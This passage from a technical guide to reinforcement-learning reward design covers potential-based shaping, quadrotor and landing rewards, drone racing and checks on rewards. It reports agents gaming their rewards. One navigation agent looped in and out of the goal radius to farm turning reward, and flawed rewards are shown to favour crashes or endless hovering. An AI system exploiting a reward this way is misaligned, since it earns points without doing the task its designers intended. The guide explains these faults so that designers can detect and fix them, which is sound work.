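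where m is 1 if the main engine fires and k is 1 if a side engine fires. Both are otherwise 0. The potential falls with distance from the pad, speed and tilt, and rises when a leg touches the ground. On the last step, a reward of +100 for coming to rest, or −100 for crashing or leaving the screen, replaces this formula.

The first two terms lack the γ of the theorem. To see what difference that makes, split them into a part that has the right form and a remainder:

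Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

By the theorem, the part in square brackets does not affect which policy is best. The remainder, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), is an extra reward at every step for being in a high-potential state. At γ = 0.99, this reward is one hundredth of the potential.

The size of this effect depends on the range of the potential, and the score that counts as solving an episode, 200 without discounting, gives a lower bound on that range. The landing bonus supplies 100 of those points and the engines only subtract points, so in a solved episode the potential has to rise by at least 100 between the start and the touchdown. At γ = 0.99, the remainder is therefore at least 1 point smaller for a step near the start than for a step near the touchdown. This difference is more than three times the penalty for firing the main engine, so the effect of the missing γ is not negligible.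 It rewards the agent for quickly getting close, slow and upright, which is roughly what the task requires anyway. At γ = 0.999 the effect is a tenth as large, and without discounting it disappears.

The reward departs from the theorem in a second way. Lunar Lander does not set the potential to zero on the last step, so a craft keeps whatever potential it had just before the end. Without discounting, its total is

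Φ(before the last step) − Φ(start) − engine costs ± 100

A craft that crashes gently beside the pad therefore scores higher than one that crashes at speed far away. Strictly speaking, this changes the task. It also rewards an agent that cannot land yet for crashing more gently and closer to the pad, which a potential that returns to zero would not do.

The potential that the agent keeps is also its main reason to land on the pad, since the final bonus is the same everywhere. Simmons and colleagues wanted their agents to aim between the flags, as human players do, so they changed the final bonus. A landing within 0.2 units of the pad's centre still earns 100 points. A landing just outside that range earns 75, and the bonus falls to zero at the edge of the screen. This change belongs in the final reward because landing on the pad is part of the task they had in mind. They also considered extra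 rewards for caution, risk-taking or fuel economy to make their simulated partners behave more differently from one another, but decided against them because such rewards build in the designer's biases.

### An agent that kept entering and leaving the goal area

A reward can include one correct difference of potentials and still fail because of another term. In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to navigate simulated buildings it had not seen before. The agent gets a photograph and has to reach the place where the photograph was taken, using only its camera. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 30 degrees, or stop, which ends the episode.

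The usual reward for this task has a bonus for stopping within a set radius of the goal, a small penalty for every step, and the reduction in distance to the goal since the previous step. The last term is a difference of potentials without the γ, as in Lunar Lander. Earlier researchers added two terms so that the agent would also look at the goal. One rewarded turning towards the goal and the other rewarded stopping while facing it, both only within the goal radius.

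Yadav and colleagues found that their agent never ended the episode. It entered the radius, turned to look at the goal, left the radius, turned back and started again. The reward for turning towards the goal applied only inside the radius, so the agent could turn away outside it without losing points. If the agent turns 90 degrees (about 1.57 radians) towards the goal on each visit, it earns about 1.57 points each time. It loses on the way out what it gains from the distance term on the way in, so the only net loss from the loop is the penalty for each step.

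They fixed this by defining the angle everywhere. Inside the radius, it is the actual angle between the agent's heading and the goal, and outside it is always π, the largest possible angle. The intermediate reward is the decrease in this angle from one step to the next. An agent that enters with the goal at 90 degrees earns π/2 for entering and another π/2 for turning to face the goal. When it leaves, it loses π. The loop therefore earns no net intermediate reward, and the agent still incurs the penalty for every step.

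Agents that had been able to exploit the old reward stopped doing so with the new one. Yadav and colleagues also compared the rewards in an agent with a smaller, conventional image network. The share of episodes in which it reached the goal hardly changed, from 60.6 to 59.9 per cent, but a score that also counts how direct the route was rose from 27.9 to 33.5. These figures do not measure how much the exploit had affected the stronger agent's performance. Yadav and colleagues suspect that nobody had noticed the fault because it only becomes apparent in large enough experiments. If they are right, a shaping reward that works well in small experiments may still have a loop that a more capable agent will find.

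A designer can look for such loops before training by choosing a path that returns to its starting state and adding up the shaping rewards along it. If the sum is positive and exceeds any other losses along the path, the agent can gain by repeating it. The same check is useful for a reward function learned from people if it rewards intermediate steps.

### How much a potential helps

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it or learn faster.

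The ideal potential of a state would be the return that the best policy earns from there. Klassen points out that the best return in the shaped task would then be zero from every state, which would make learning easy. The average shaped reward would be zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse action, so the agent could judge an action by its immediate reward alone. But a designer who knew these returns would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough guess.

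Ng and colleagues tested such guesses in a gridworld where the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one and loses 1 point per step. A move goes in the chosen direction with a probability of 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so the agent should make about 0.8 cells of progress per step. They therefore set each cell's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −12.5 for a cell ten cells away. They also tried half this potential, to see how well a guess that was too small would work.

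In a second gridworld, the agent has to collect four flags in order before it goes to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide here, because an agent that has missed the flags gains nothing by being close. The potential instead counts the subgoals completed:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of how many steps a direct trip to the goal takes. If t is 40, completing the second subgoal raises the potential from −28 to −20. The state has to record which flags the agent has already collected, just as it had to record the first engine in the engine test. Klassen concludes from these experiments that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards.

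For the simplest learning method, though, a potential that satisfies the theorem makes no difference. The policy-gradient update described earlier subtracts the average return, so if all episodes start from the same state, subtracting the same Φ(s₀) from every episode's return doesn't change the advantages. The added rewards therefore don't help an agent that is rewarded only for landing and has never landed, because all its advantages remain zero.

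Shaping can help when a critic estimates future rewards and the agent does not wait for the end of the episode to judge an action. If an untrained critic estimates zero for every state, then after one step the agent credits its action with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is positive if the craft has moved to a sufficiently better state. The agent therefore gets useful feedback long before its first landing. As the critic learns, its estimates gradually reflect that a state with a high potential has less shaping reward left to give. The credit for moving up the potential then fades, so the agent has to find the real reward before that happens.

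Some learning methods keep an estimate of the return for each action in each state. For these methods, Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose initial estimates come from the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two agents' behaviour is also indistinguishable. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess at the returns in these methods, and a bad guess can slow learning. For example, if the potential is minus the straight-line distance to a goal behind a wall, the agent initially prefers to fly at the wall and has to unlearn this.

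Adding a constant to the potential can affect early learning. Suppose one designer lets the potential run from 0 far from the pad to 100 beside it, and another lets it run from −100 to 0. If the final potential is zero in both cases, the theorem applies to both, and the best policy is the same. At γ = 0.99, however, a craft under the first potential loses 1 point a step when it hovers beside the pad and nothing when it hovers far away. Under the second, it loses nothing beside the pad and gains 1 point a step far away. Over a whole episode, these rewards don't change how policies rank, but an agent with an untrained critic may at first learn to stay away from the pad.

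In *Learning Obstacle-Avoiding Drone Navigation with PPO and SAC*, a student project at Stanford University, Du tried to train a simulated drone to fly to a goal without hitting obstacles. Du used PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), another method that uses a critic. Both struggled when the drone got a reward only for success. Du then added shaping rewards and a curriculum, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. Training scores improved significantly, but the drone did not reach the goal in any evaluation flight.

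The project changed the rewards and the curriculum together, so it does not show how much each contributed. It also illustrates why a designer should be careful with a rising training score. If the shaping reward is a proper difference of potentials, its discounted total is −Φ(s₀) in every episode, so a higher average return from the same starting states can come only from the original reward. With any other shaping reward, the score may rise only because the agent is collecting more of that reward. To check, the designer can record the original reward separately during training, along with the number of flights that reach the goal.

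## Balancing the terms of a flight reward

A hovering quadrotor should reach a point in the air, stay level, keep still and avoid straining its motors. Designers usually write a separate reward term for each aim and add the weighted terms together. The weights determine how much of one error the agent will accept to reduce another.

Song and colleagues train a quadrotor to hover from random starting positions with a short reward of this sort. At each step of 0.02 seconds, it is

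r = −(0.002 × distance + 0.002 × angle + 0.0002 × speed)

The distance from the target is in metres, the deviation from a level, forward-facing attitude in radians, and the speed in metres per second. A drone gets a reward of −0.001 if it hovers motionless and level half a metre from the target, if it passes through the target level at 5 metres per second, or if it is motionless at the target but half a radian (29 degrees) away from the level, forward-facing attitude.

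The fast drone can't stay in its current state, because one step later it is 10 centimetres past the target. The total reward over the whole flight is what matters, and the speed term affects that total in a way its designer may not expect.

| Straight approach from 2 metres away | Steps | Lost through distance | Lost through speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 metre per second | 100 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
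| At 4 metres per second | 25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

These sums leave out acceleration, braking and discounting. At four times the speed, the drone loses four times as much reward per step but takes a quarter as many steps, so the total speed penalty depends only on the length of the path. The term discourages detours and circling, but it doesn't slow the approach. A penalty on the square of the speed would slow it, because the faster approach would then lose 0.08.

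The angle term conflicts with the distance term more directly, because a quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways. Sometimes a quadrotor cannot satisfy a term at all. When Song and colleagues trained one to hover with a propeller missing, they gave no weight to its heading or its rate of turn about the vertical axis.

### Wide and narrow error functions

A penalty proportional to distance pulls equally hard at every distance. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, instead use bell-shaped rewards, which are highest at the target and fade with distance. They work at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden and want drones for industrial inspection, where precision matters more than speed. Their baseline reward is

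r = 0.05 + 0.25(0.6e^(−0.5d²) + 0.4e^(−20d²)) + 0.25e^(−4h²) + 0.1e^(−v²) + 0.15e^(−0.5θ²) − 0.1‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²

The 0.05 is a survival bonus for every step in the air. The next terms reward a small horizontal distance d, a small height error h, a low speed v and a small angle θ from the target attitude. The last term is a smoothness penalty on changes in the four motor commands a, which range from −1 to 1. A drone that hovers perfectly still at the target earns 0.80 a step.

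The horizontal term consists of a wide bell and a narrow one. The last column of the table gives a version of this term for inspection flights, with narrower bells.

| Horizontal distance | Wide bell | Narrow bell | Baseline total | Inspection total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| 1 m | 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.091 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 m | 0.132 | 0.001 | 0.133 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 m | 0.147 | 0.045 | 0.192 | 0.128 |
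| 0.1 m | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.231 | 0.166 |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A drone a metre away would earn practically nothing for moving closer if the reward used only the narrow bell. With only the wide bell, it would gain less than 0.001 a step by closing the last 10 centimetres, which almost any other term could outweigh. Together, the two bells make those 10 centimetres worth 0.019 a step in the baseline and 0.084 in the inspection version. In the baseline, an agent that changes all four motor commands by 0.2 at every step still gains slightly more reward than it loses if this keeps it on the target instead of 10 centimetres away.

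Lagos Suarez and colleagues trained three policies in simulation: a baseline, a faster "acrobatic" policy and a slower inspection policy. For the inspection policy, they also gave more weight to low speed, cut the survival bonus to 0.01 and the smoothness weight to 0.02, and ended episodes at a quarter of the baseline's speed limit. In 100 test flights from random starting points, all three policies settled within 2 per cent of the target, and at least three quarters of the flights did not overshoot it in position. As intended, the acrobatic policy settled sooner than the baseline and the inspection policy later. But the rewards and the rules for ending an episode changed together, so the tests do not separate the effect of the narrower bell-shaped reward terms from that of the lower speed limit.

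### Landing softly on a moving ship

The designer of a landing reward has to balance softness against accuracy and time. In *Reinforcement Learning based Optimal Guidance for Landing the Variable Skew Quad Plane*, Yıkılmaz and De Wagter (2025) compared five combinations of reward terms for landing a drone on a simulated ship's deck that rises and falls with the waves. The agent commands accelerations, which a conventional controller carries out.

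Rewarded only for getting closer to the deck, the drone touched down at a median speed of about 3 metres per second. This reward is a difference of potentials like those in the previous section (without the γ), so every landing from the same starting point earns roughly the same total, and discounting favours the landing that earns it soonest. Yıkılmaz and De Wagter added a penalty on the square of the touchdown speed, which greatly reduced that speed. When they also added a reward for slowing down on the way, the touchdown speed fell close to zero.

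Yıkılmaz and De Wagter tried two versions of the touchdown penalty. One used the drone's speed relative to the deck, and the other added the squares of the drone's and the deck's vertical speeds. Combined with the other two terms, the relative version landed the drone somewhat closer to the centre of the deck, but they chose the second version because low touchdown speed was their priority. They then tried five weights for it between 10 and 100 and settled on 25. At 100 the median touchdown speed was only 0.01 metres per second, but weights far above 100 led to extremely long flights or to no landing at all.

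Finally, they tested the policy in a simulation that replayed a real ship's recorded motion, and compared it with a conventional controller that tracks the deck's position and speed.

| | Learned policy | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Mean touchdown speed | 0.10 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Highest touchdown speed | 0.23 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Mean distance from the centre | 6.9 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Mean time to land | 15.3 s | 9.0 s |

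Damage starts at a landing speed of about 0.5 metres per second, so the softer landings are worthwhile. The policy achieves them by landing less accurately and taking longer.

The choice between the two penalties is less well supported. Judging by the notation, the touchdown speed in these results is the drone's own vertical speed, the same quantity the chosen penalty reduces. But the force of the impact depends on the drone's speed relative to the deck. A drone sinking at 0.55 metres per second onto a deck sinking at 0.50 lands at a relative speed of only 0.05, yet the chosen penalty deducts 25 × (0.55² + 0.50²) = 13.8 points. This penalty encourages the drone to wait until the deck is nearly still, which is a safe habit, but comparing the two penalties by relative speed might have given a different result.

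### Smooth in simulation, hot motors in flight

The Luleå and ship-landing policies never left the simulator. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, describe what happened when their research group put trained policies on a real racing quadrotor. A pilot commands rates of rotation, and the policy sets the four motors so that the craft follows. The group's earlier system, Neuroflight, used a reward with five terms, where each motor command should lie between 0 and 1:

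- up to 1,000 points for low average motor output, paid only while the error in rotation is below a threshold
- minus 100 times the largest change in any motor's command since the last step
- plus the reduction in the rotation error since the last step
- minus a billion times the amount by which commands exceed the maximum
- minus a billion for each motor that stands still while the pilot is commanding a rotation

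A craft whose motors average 34 per cent output earns 660 points a step for staying below the error threshold. The penalty for a jump of 0.1 in a motor command is only 10 points, so rapid corrections are well worth making if they keep the error below the threshold. The penalty also counts only the largest jump, so once one motor has jumped, the other three can jump just as far without increasing it.

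The policies nevertheless flew smoothly in simulation. On the real quadrotor, the motor commands oscillated rapidly, and the motors heated up and drained the battery. Only one of dozens of policies was controllable in the air, and Mysore and colleagues had to limit their test flights with it to keep the motors from failing. The oscillation peaked at about 330 cycles a second. Their own controller issues about 730 commands a second, so if Neuroflight's ran at a similar rate, its commands reversed at almost every step.

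Several omissions made this possible. The reward had no term for heat or electric current, and the simulated tests did not measure the current. The policy observed the rotation error and its latest change but not its own previous command, so it lost points for changing a number it could not observe. In training, the simulated pilot commanded one sudden rotation per episode, held it for a few seconds and then commanded none, while real pilots vary their commands constantly.

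Mysore and colleagues mostly blame the reward, which they think earlier tuning had fitted too closely to one simulator and one network. To support this, they replayed recorded motor commands in the simulator. After 0.003 seconds, about two controller steps, the simulated rotation differed from the real one by only 3 degrees per second on average. They conclude that the simulator is accurate enough for a controller that reacts so quickly. However, small errors can build up when each command depends on the result of the last one. To check for this, they gave one of their new controllers the same pilot commands in simulation and in flight, and the two flights stayed close. Because they tested a new controller, this doesn't show how much the simulator had contributed to the old oscillation.

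### Multiplying the terms instead of adding them

The new reward combines three scores between 0 and 1: one for following the pilot's commands, one for smooth motor commands, and one for keeping the motors near the 34 per cent output that hovering requires. It is the geometric mean of the scores (the cube root of their product) rather than their sum. The following made-up scores show the difference.

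| Tracking | Output | Smoothness | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Under the ordinary average, a policy can make up for violent motor commands with excellent tracking, whereas the geometric mean ranks the mediocre but balanced policy higher. A given improvement also raises the geometric mean most when it is made to the weakest score. Raising the smoothness in the first row from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.12 to the geometric mean but only 0.03 to the average. However, if one score is zero, the geometric mean stays at zero however much the other two improve, so Mysore and colleagues add a small constant to every score.

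A designer who multiplies the terms must still choose how they trade off against each other. The tracking score reaches zero at an error of 300 degrees per second, and the smoothness score reaches zero when the commands jump across their whole range. A change of 0.1 in every motor command therefore lowers the reward as much as a tracking error of 30 degrees per second, if everything else is perfect. Changing the limit of 300 degrees per second would change this trade-off.

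Mysore and colleagues also let the policy observe its previous command and trained it on continuously varying pilot commands. Training took less than 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours, and every policy they trained could fly the real craft.

| | Tracking error in simulation | Tracking error in flight | Motor current in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight's best policy | 7.30°/s | 5.19°/s | 22.87 A |
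| New policies, average | 6.75°/s | 4.20°/s | 5.86 A |
| Conventional controller | 11.41°/s | 5.01°/s | 8.07 A |

The oscillation's peak fell to about 130 cycles a second and became much weaker. The old policy drew nearly four times as much current in flight as the new one, but their tracking errors in simulation were almost the same, so a designer who judged them by simulated tracking would have missed the fault. Even with the new reward, longer training improved simulated results but seemed to make the real motor commands noisier, so Mysore and colleagues stopped training after about a million steps.

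The new policies still had one imbalance. They followed commands to turn about the vertical axis most closely, sometimes at the expense of roll and pitch. This is likely because a single tracking score covers all three axes, and the geometric mean limits trade-offs between scores but not within a score.

The reward, the observations and the training commands all changed at once, so the flights do not show how much the multiplication contributed. Mysore and colleagues therefore compared adding and multiplying on four standard control tasks, with three learning methods. In 19 of 24 comparisons, results varied less between runs when the terms were multiplied. In a pendulum-balancing task, some agents trained on a sum ignored the terms for speed and effort, while those trained on a product always satisfied them. A simulated runner trained with PPO on a sum scored higher on the sum than one trained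 on a product (1,875 against 1,435) but lower on the product (602 against 644). It had gained speed by straining its joints and using more energy. Multiplying did not always help. Soft actor-critic failed to learn a four-legged walking task with a multiplied reward, although it also failed there when the only reward was a rescaled score for forward progress.

### A survival bonus and gradually rising penalties

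Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2023), in *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, took 18 seconds on a laptop to train a policy that sets the motor speeds of a real Crazyflie drone. Their reward subtracts the squared errors in position, velocity and rate of rotation, and a penalty for the wrong orientation. It also penalizes control effort, measured as the squared difference between the motor commands and a fixed baseline. Without the baseline, this term would penalize all motor output and so reward a drone for falling.

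The effort term penalizes a motor for running far above the baseline, even if its command is steady. The smoothness term penalizes changes in the command, so a motor that flickers slightly around the baseline loses points for smoothness but not for effort.

Since all these terms are negative, a constant survival bonus at every step keeps the agent from getting a higher total reward by crashing early. The penalties are also mild at first. Every 100,000 steps, Eschmann and colleagues multiplied the weights by fixed factors until they reached their final values. The weights on position errors and especially motor commands increased the most. This curriculum gives the agent time to learn to stay in the air before precision and efficient motor use matter much.

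To find out which parts of the method matter, they removed one part at a time and trained 50 policies with different random seeds for each version. They then flew the first ten policies of each version on the real drone, at a fixed position and, after longer training, along a figure of eight.

| Version | Held position without crashing (300,000 training steps) | Completed the figure of eight (3 million steps) |
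|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| No curriculum | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| No record of past commands | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| No motor delay in the simulator | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The curriculum mainly shortens training, since policies without it caught up after ten times as much training. The simulator has to include the motor delay, because real motors take time to reach the commanded speed, and on a drone this small the lag spans many control steps. Without it, the policy learns to fly a drone that responds instantly. The record of past commands also helps the policy handle this delay by showing which changes of speed are still under way.

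After 300,000 training steps, policies trained with and without the curriculum both averaged 444 steps per simulated flight. On the real drone, all ten policies trained with the curriculum flew, compared with only one of the ten trained without it. As with Neuroflight's motor current, the simulated result did not predict this difference.

Lagos Suarez and colleagues kept the survival bonus and let their policies observe the previous command, but left out the gradually rising penalties. Their bell-shaped rewards are positive, so continuing to fly usually earns more than crashing even without a bonus. Genesis World's *Training a drone hover policy with RL*, a tutorial for a newer simulator, replaces the bonus with a fixed penalty for crashing. Its policy also observes the previous command, and its reward penalises large changes in the commands.

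A survival bonus can also be too large for the task. In another of Song and colleagues' tasks, a drone must fly through a gate and hover at a target behind it. It gets 0.1 points for each step without hitting the gate or the ground, minus the small penalties of the hover reward. A drone that hovers in front of the gate, 2 metres from the target, earns 0.096 a step, compared with 0.1 at the target. If γ = 0.99 and there is no time limit, waiting is worth 9.6 points and success at most 10. A collision gives −0.1 and ends the episode, so trying to get through is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 96 per cent of the time. Song and colleagues report that their method can learn the task, but the reward leaves little room for failed attempts early in training.

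### Racing: progress, the view of the gate and collisions

The Genesis World tutorial takes its reward design from drone racing, so it rewards flying from target to target. The drone earns points for reducing its squared distance to a target, and as soon as it comes within 10 centimetres, a new target appears elsewhere. No term rewards holding still, although the tutorial presents the task as reaching a point and holding position there.

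In a race, the main reward term is progress towards the next gate, and a designer has no reason to penalise speed. If the drone gets v metres closer at every step, a long flight has a return of v/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so doubling the speed doubles the return.

A crash ends the drone's reward for speed, and the discount factor γ determines how much that loss matters. Suppose a drone can fly safely for a reward of v per step, or twice as fast for 2v per step with a chance p of crashing at each step. The fast flight has an expected return of 2v/(1 − γ(1 − p)). At γ = 0.99, this exceeds the return of the safe flight as long as p is below about 1 per cent, even though a drone with a 1 per cent risk crashes after 100 steps on average. A collision penalty as large as the whole return of the safe flight would lower this threshold to about 0.5 per cent.

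Swift, a University of Zurich drone described in *Nature* in 2023, is the best-known early example. Its reward combined progress, a bonus for keeping the next gate in the camera's view, and a penalty for collisions. It beat human champions, but only in a controlled laboratory setting (*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, Popular Science).

Some later designs omit the bonus for keeping the gate in view. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a policy that flies directly from camera images. Its reward includes terms for progress and for passing gates, and a penalty on the rate of rotation, but no term for looking at the gate. Such a policy probably doesn't need one, because a drone that loses sight of the gate is likely to miss it and lose the reward for progress. A policy that receives its position from the simulator during training can point the camera anywhere without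 losing reward, so its designer has a reason to add the term.

*SkyDreamer* also has no collision penalty. A crash ends the episode with a final reward of zero, so the drone loses only its future rewards. The bonus for passing a gate is largest at the centre and falls to zero at the edges, which encourages the drone to keep a safe distance from the frame. The drone gets the same bonus for passing two invisible gates, one just before the real gate and one just after it, which account for the gate's thickness and the drone's size. With this arrangement, the drone learned to climb before accelerating, instead of heading straight for the gate.

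In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots at a competition in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a course of 11 gates, each with a 1.5-metre opening, on which the drone could use only its own sensors. It flew two laps in 16.56 seconds and reached about 102 kilometres an hour, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. Its designers trained the policy in a physics simulator without images, because a separate system estimates the drone's position from the camera. The drone came third in a race between four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid the others.

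ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that at the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat a different autonomous drone, from the team TII Racing. They were tied at four races each when the drone hit a gate in the final race and could not recover, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. A researcher from the team told the newspaper that the difference between them was Kim's ability to keep flying after a crash, which their drone lacked. If training episodes end at the first collision, as they do in *SkyDreamer*, the agent never practises flying on after one, however well the designer has balanced the other terms.

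## Checking and tuning a reward before trusting it

Designers usually choose a reward's terms and weights by trial and error. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* breaks the process into four steps: write a candidate reward, pick a learning method, train a policy and, if it behaves wrongly, change the reward and start again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way.

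The process often produces a policy that works. But unwanted behaviour can come from the reward, the learning method or its settings. A designer who always responds by changing the reward may only be compensating for a badly chosen discount factor.

### Rewards that suit one learning method

Booth and colleagues measured this effect in a gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The success measure is the number of steps out of 200 at which the agent is not hungry. A reward assigns a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and removed the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196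 rewards.

They trained ten agents with each reward, counted the steps without hunger throughout training, and ranked the rewards by this count. Then they changed one setting of the learning method and ranked them again. The rankings hardly agreed. Between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, their correlation was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, a reward that did better than another under the first setting had only about a 54 per cent chance of doing better than it under the second.

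Chance probably explains some of the disagreement, since ten runs per reward make each ranking noisy. But the most extreme reversals persisted in 1,000 further runs. One reward gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it were free of hunger in about 24 per cent of training steps with γ = 0.8, but only 3 per cent with γ = 0.99.

Changing the learning method had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested 107 rewards that experts had written by hand. With one of them, an agent trained with a variant of the deep Q-network spent 232,055 of a million steps without hunger, while one trained with A2C spent only 107. The researchers chose this example because the gap was so large, and in 30 further runs it shrank to about 139,000 steps against 15,000. The highest correlation in reward performance between any two methods was 0.25, between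 PPO and A2C, the two policy-gradient methods.

A reward that works well with PPO may therefore fail with another method. It is also a poor basis for comparing methods, because it favours the method its designer used to tune it.

### How experts judge rewards

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the method and its settings. They tried about four rewards each, and 97 per cent added intermediate rewards, although the available methods could learn from the success measure alone.

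Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that was correct for at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard methods. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 with the deep Q-network variant, while their final reward scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but their definition is broad enough to include a final reward that is best with two of the methods and clearly worse with the third.

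A more serious result is that for 16 of the 30 final rewards, the best policy under that reward failed the task in at least some layouts. This doesn't depend on any learning method, because the gridworld is small enough to compute the best policy directly.

The main cause was that participants judged each state separately instead of adding up rewards over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These rewards rank the states sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink.

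A rough calculation shows why. An agent that drinks at every step is hungry but not thirsty about 90 per cent of the time, and both hungry and thirsty the other 10 per cent, so it earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 points a step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. The agent earns 2.7 points on the way there and about 10 while it eats, because thirst returns after ten steps on average. It then loses 9 on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, even if the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food. If the food is only three steps away, the agent earns 0.49 a step, so eating is worthwhile. Likewise, 25 of the 30 rewards in the study were correct when food and water were close together, but only 14 were when they were as far apart as possible.

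Booth and colleagues suggest that designers define two rewards, one to state the task and one to tune freely as a setting of the learning method. Designers can then change the second reward to speed up learning and still judge the result by the first.

### Eight checks for a reward

A designer can often find a fault in a reward without training anything. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and drew up eight checks for such faults. The examples in the right-hand column apply these checks to flight.

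| What to check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include guidance on how to act, as well as measuring outcomes? | Points for being slow near the pad |
| Do the returns rank episodes as people would? | A long hover scores higher than a landing |
| How much risk is worth taking under this reward? | A small bonus justifies a likely crash |
| Do trained policies repeat unwanted behaviour that earns reward? | Circling the start to collect points for progress |
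| Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | No term for motor heat |
| Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Separate penalties for height and for distance from the pad |
| Did the designer tune the reward by trial and error? | Raising a bonus until PPO happens to land |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | No time limit or discount factor given |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first five checks as a fault and failing any of the last three as a warning.

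The check that Knox considers most powerful is whether a reward ranks two episodes the way everybody would. For example, everybody would rank a car that stays parked above one that crashes halfway through its drive. But if the car gets 1 point for progress at each of four steps and then loses 1 for crashing, the crashed drive earns 3 points and the parked car earns 0. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine published rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of them.

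### Ranking three landings on paper

The same method works for a landing craft. Suppose the craft starts 50 metres above the pad and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The first draft of the reward gives 1 point for each metre closer to the pad, takes 1 away for each metre further from it, and gives 0.2 for every step spent upright. A landing earns 100 and a crash −20. The designer writes down three upright flights, from best to worst:

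- a steady descent and a clean landing at step 300
- a descent at the same speed to 2 metres above the pad, then hovering until time runs out
- a fast fall that ends in a crash on the pad at step 100

Without discounting, the landing earns 50 points for progress, 60 for staying upright and 100 for touching down, a total of 210. The table gives the returns of all three flights under this draft and a second one, which drops the reward for staying upright and raises the crash penalty to 100.

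| Flight | First draft, no discounting | First draft, γ = 0.99 | Second draft, no discounting | Second draft, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean landing | 210 | 39.8 | 150 | 20.8 |
| Long hover | 248 | 35.7 | 48 | 15.7 |
| Crash | 50 | 37.0 | −50 | −5.3 |

The first draft ranks the outcomes wrongly with and without discounting. Without discounting, hovering scores highest because it collects 200 points for staying upright. With γ = 0.99, landing scores highest, but crashing scores higher than hovering because the falling craft collects its progress points early and discounting reduces its penalty from 20 points to 7.4. The designer therefore has to calculate the scores with the discount factor that the agent will use in training. The second draft ranks the outcomes as intended with and without discounting.

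The second draft may still encourage too much risk. Suppose an attempt to land succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends in a crash. Without discounting, its average return is 150q − 50(1 − q), which exceeds the 48 points for hovering when q is above 49 per cent. With γ = 0.99, q has to exceed 81 per cent. Knox and colleagues call this threshold, where the safe and risky options are worth the same, the indifference point. For cars, they convert it into kilometres per collision and compare the result with the records of human drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

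For a landing attempt to be worthwhile only above a 95 per cent chance of success, the crash penalty has to be 1,940 without discounting, or about 300 with γ = 0.99. A penalty this heavy may discourage an untrained agent from trying to land, so the designer can raise it gradually, as Eschmann and colleagues did for their hovering drone.

Some learning programs also alter the reward by clipping it to the range from −1 to 1 before using it. Knox gives the example of a reward with −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. After clipping, the penalty for a collision would be only −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

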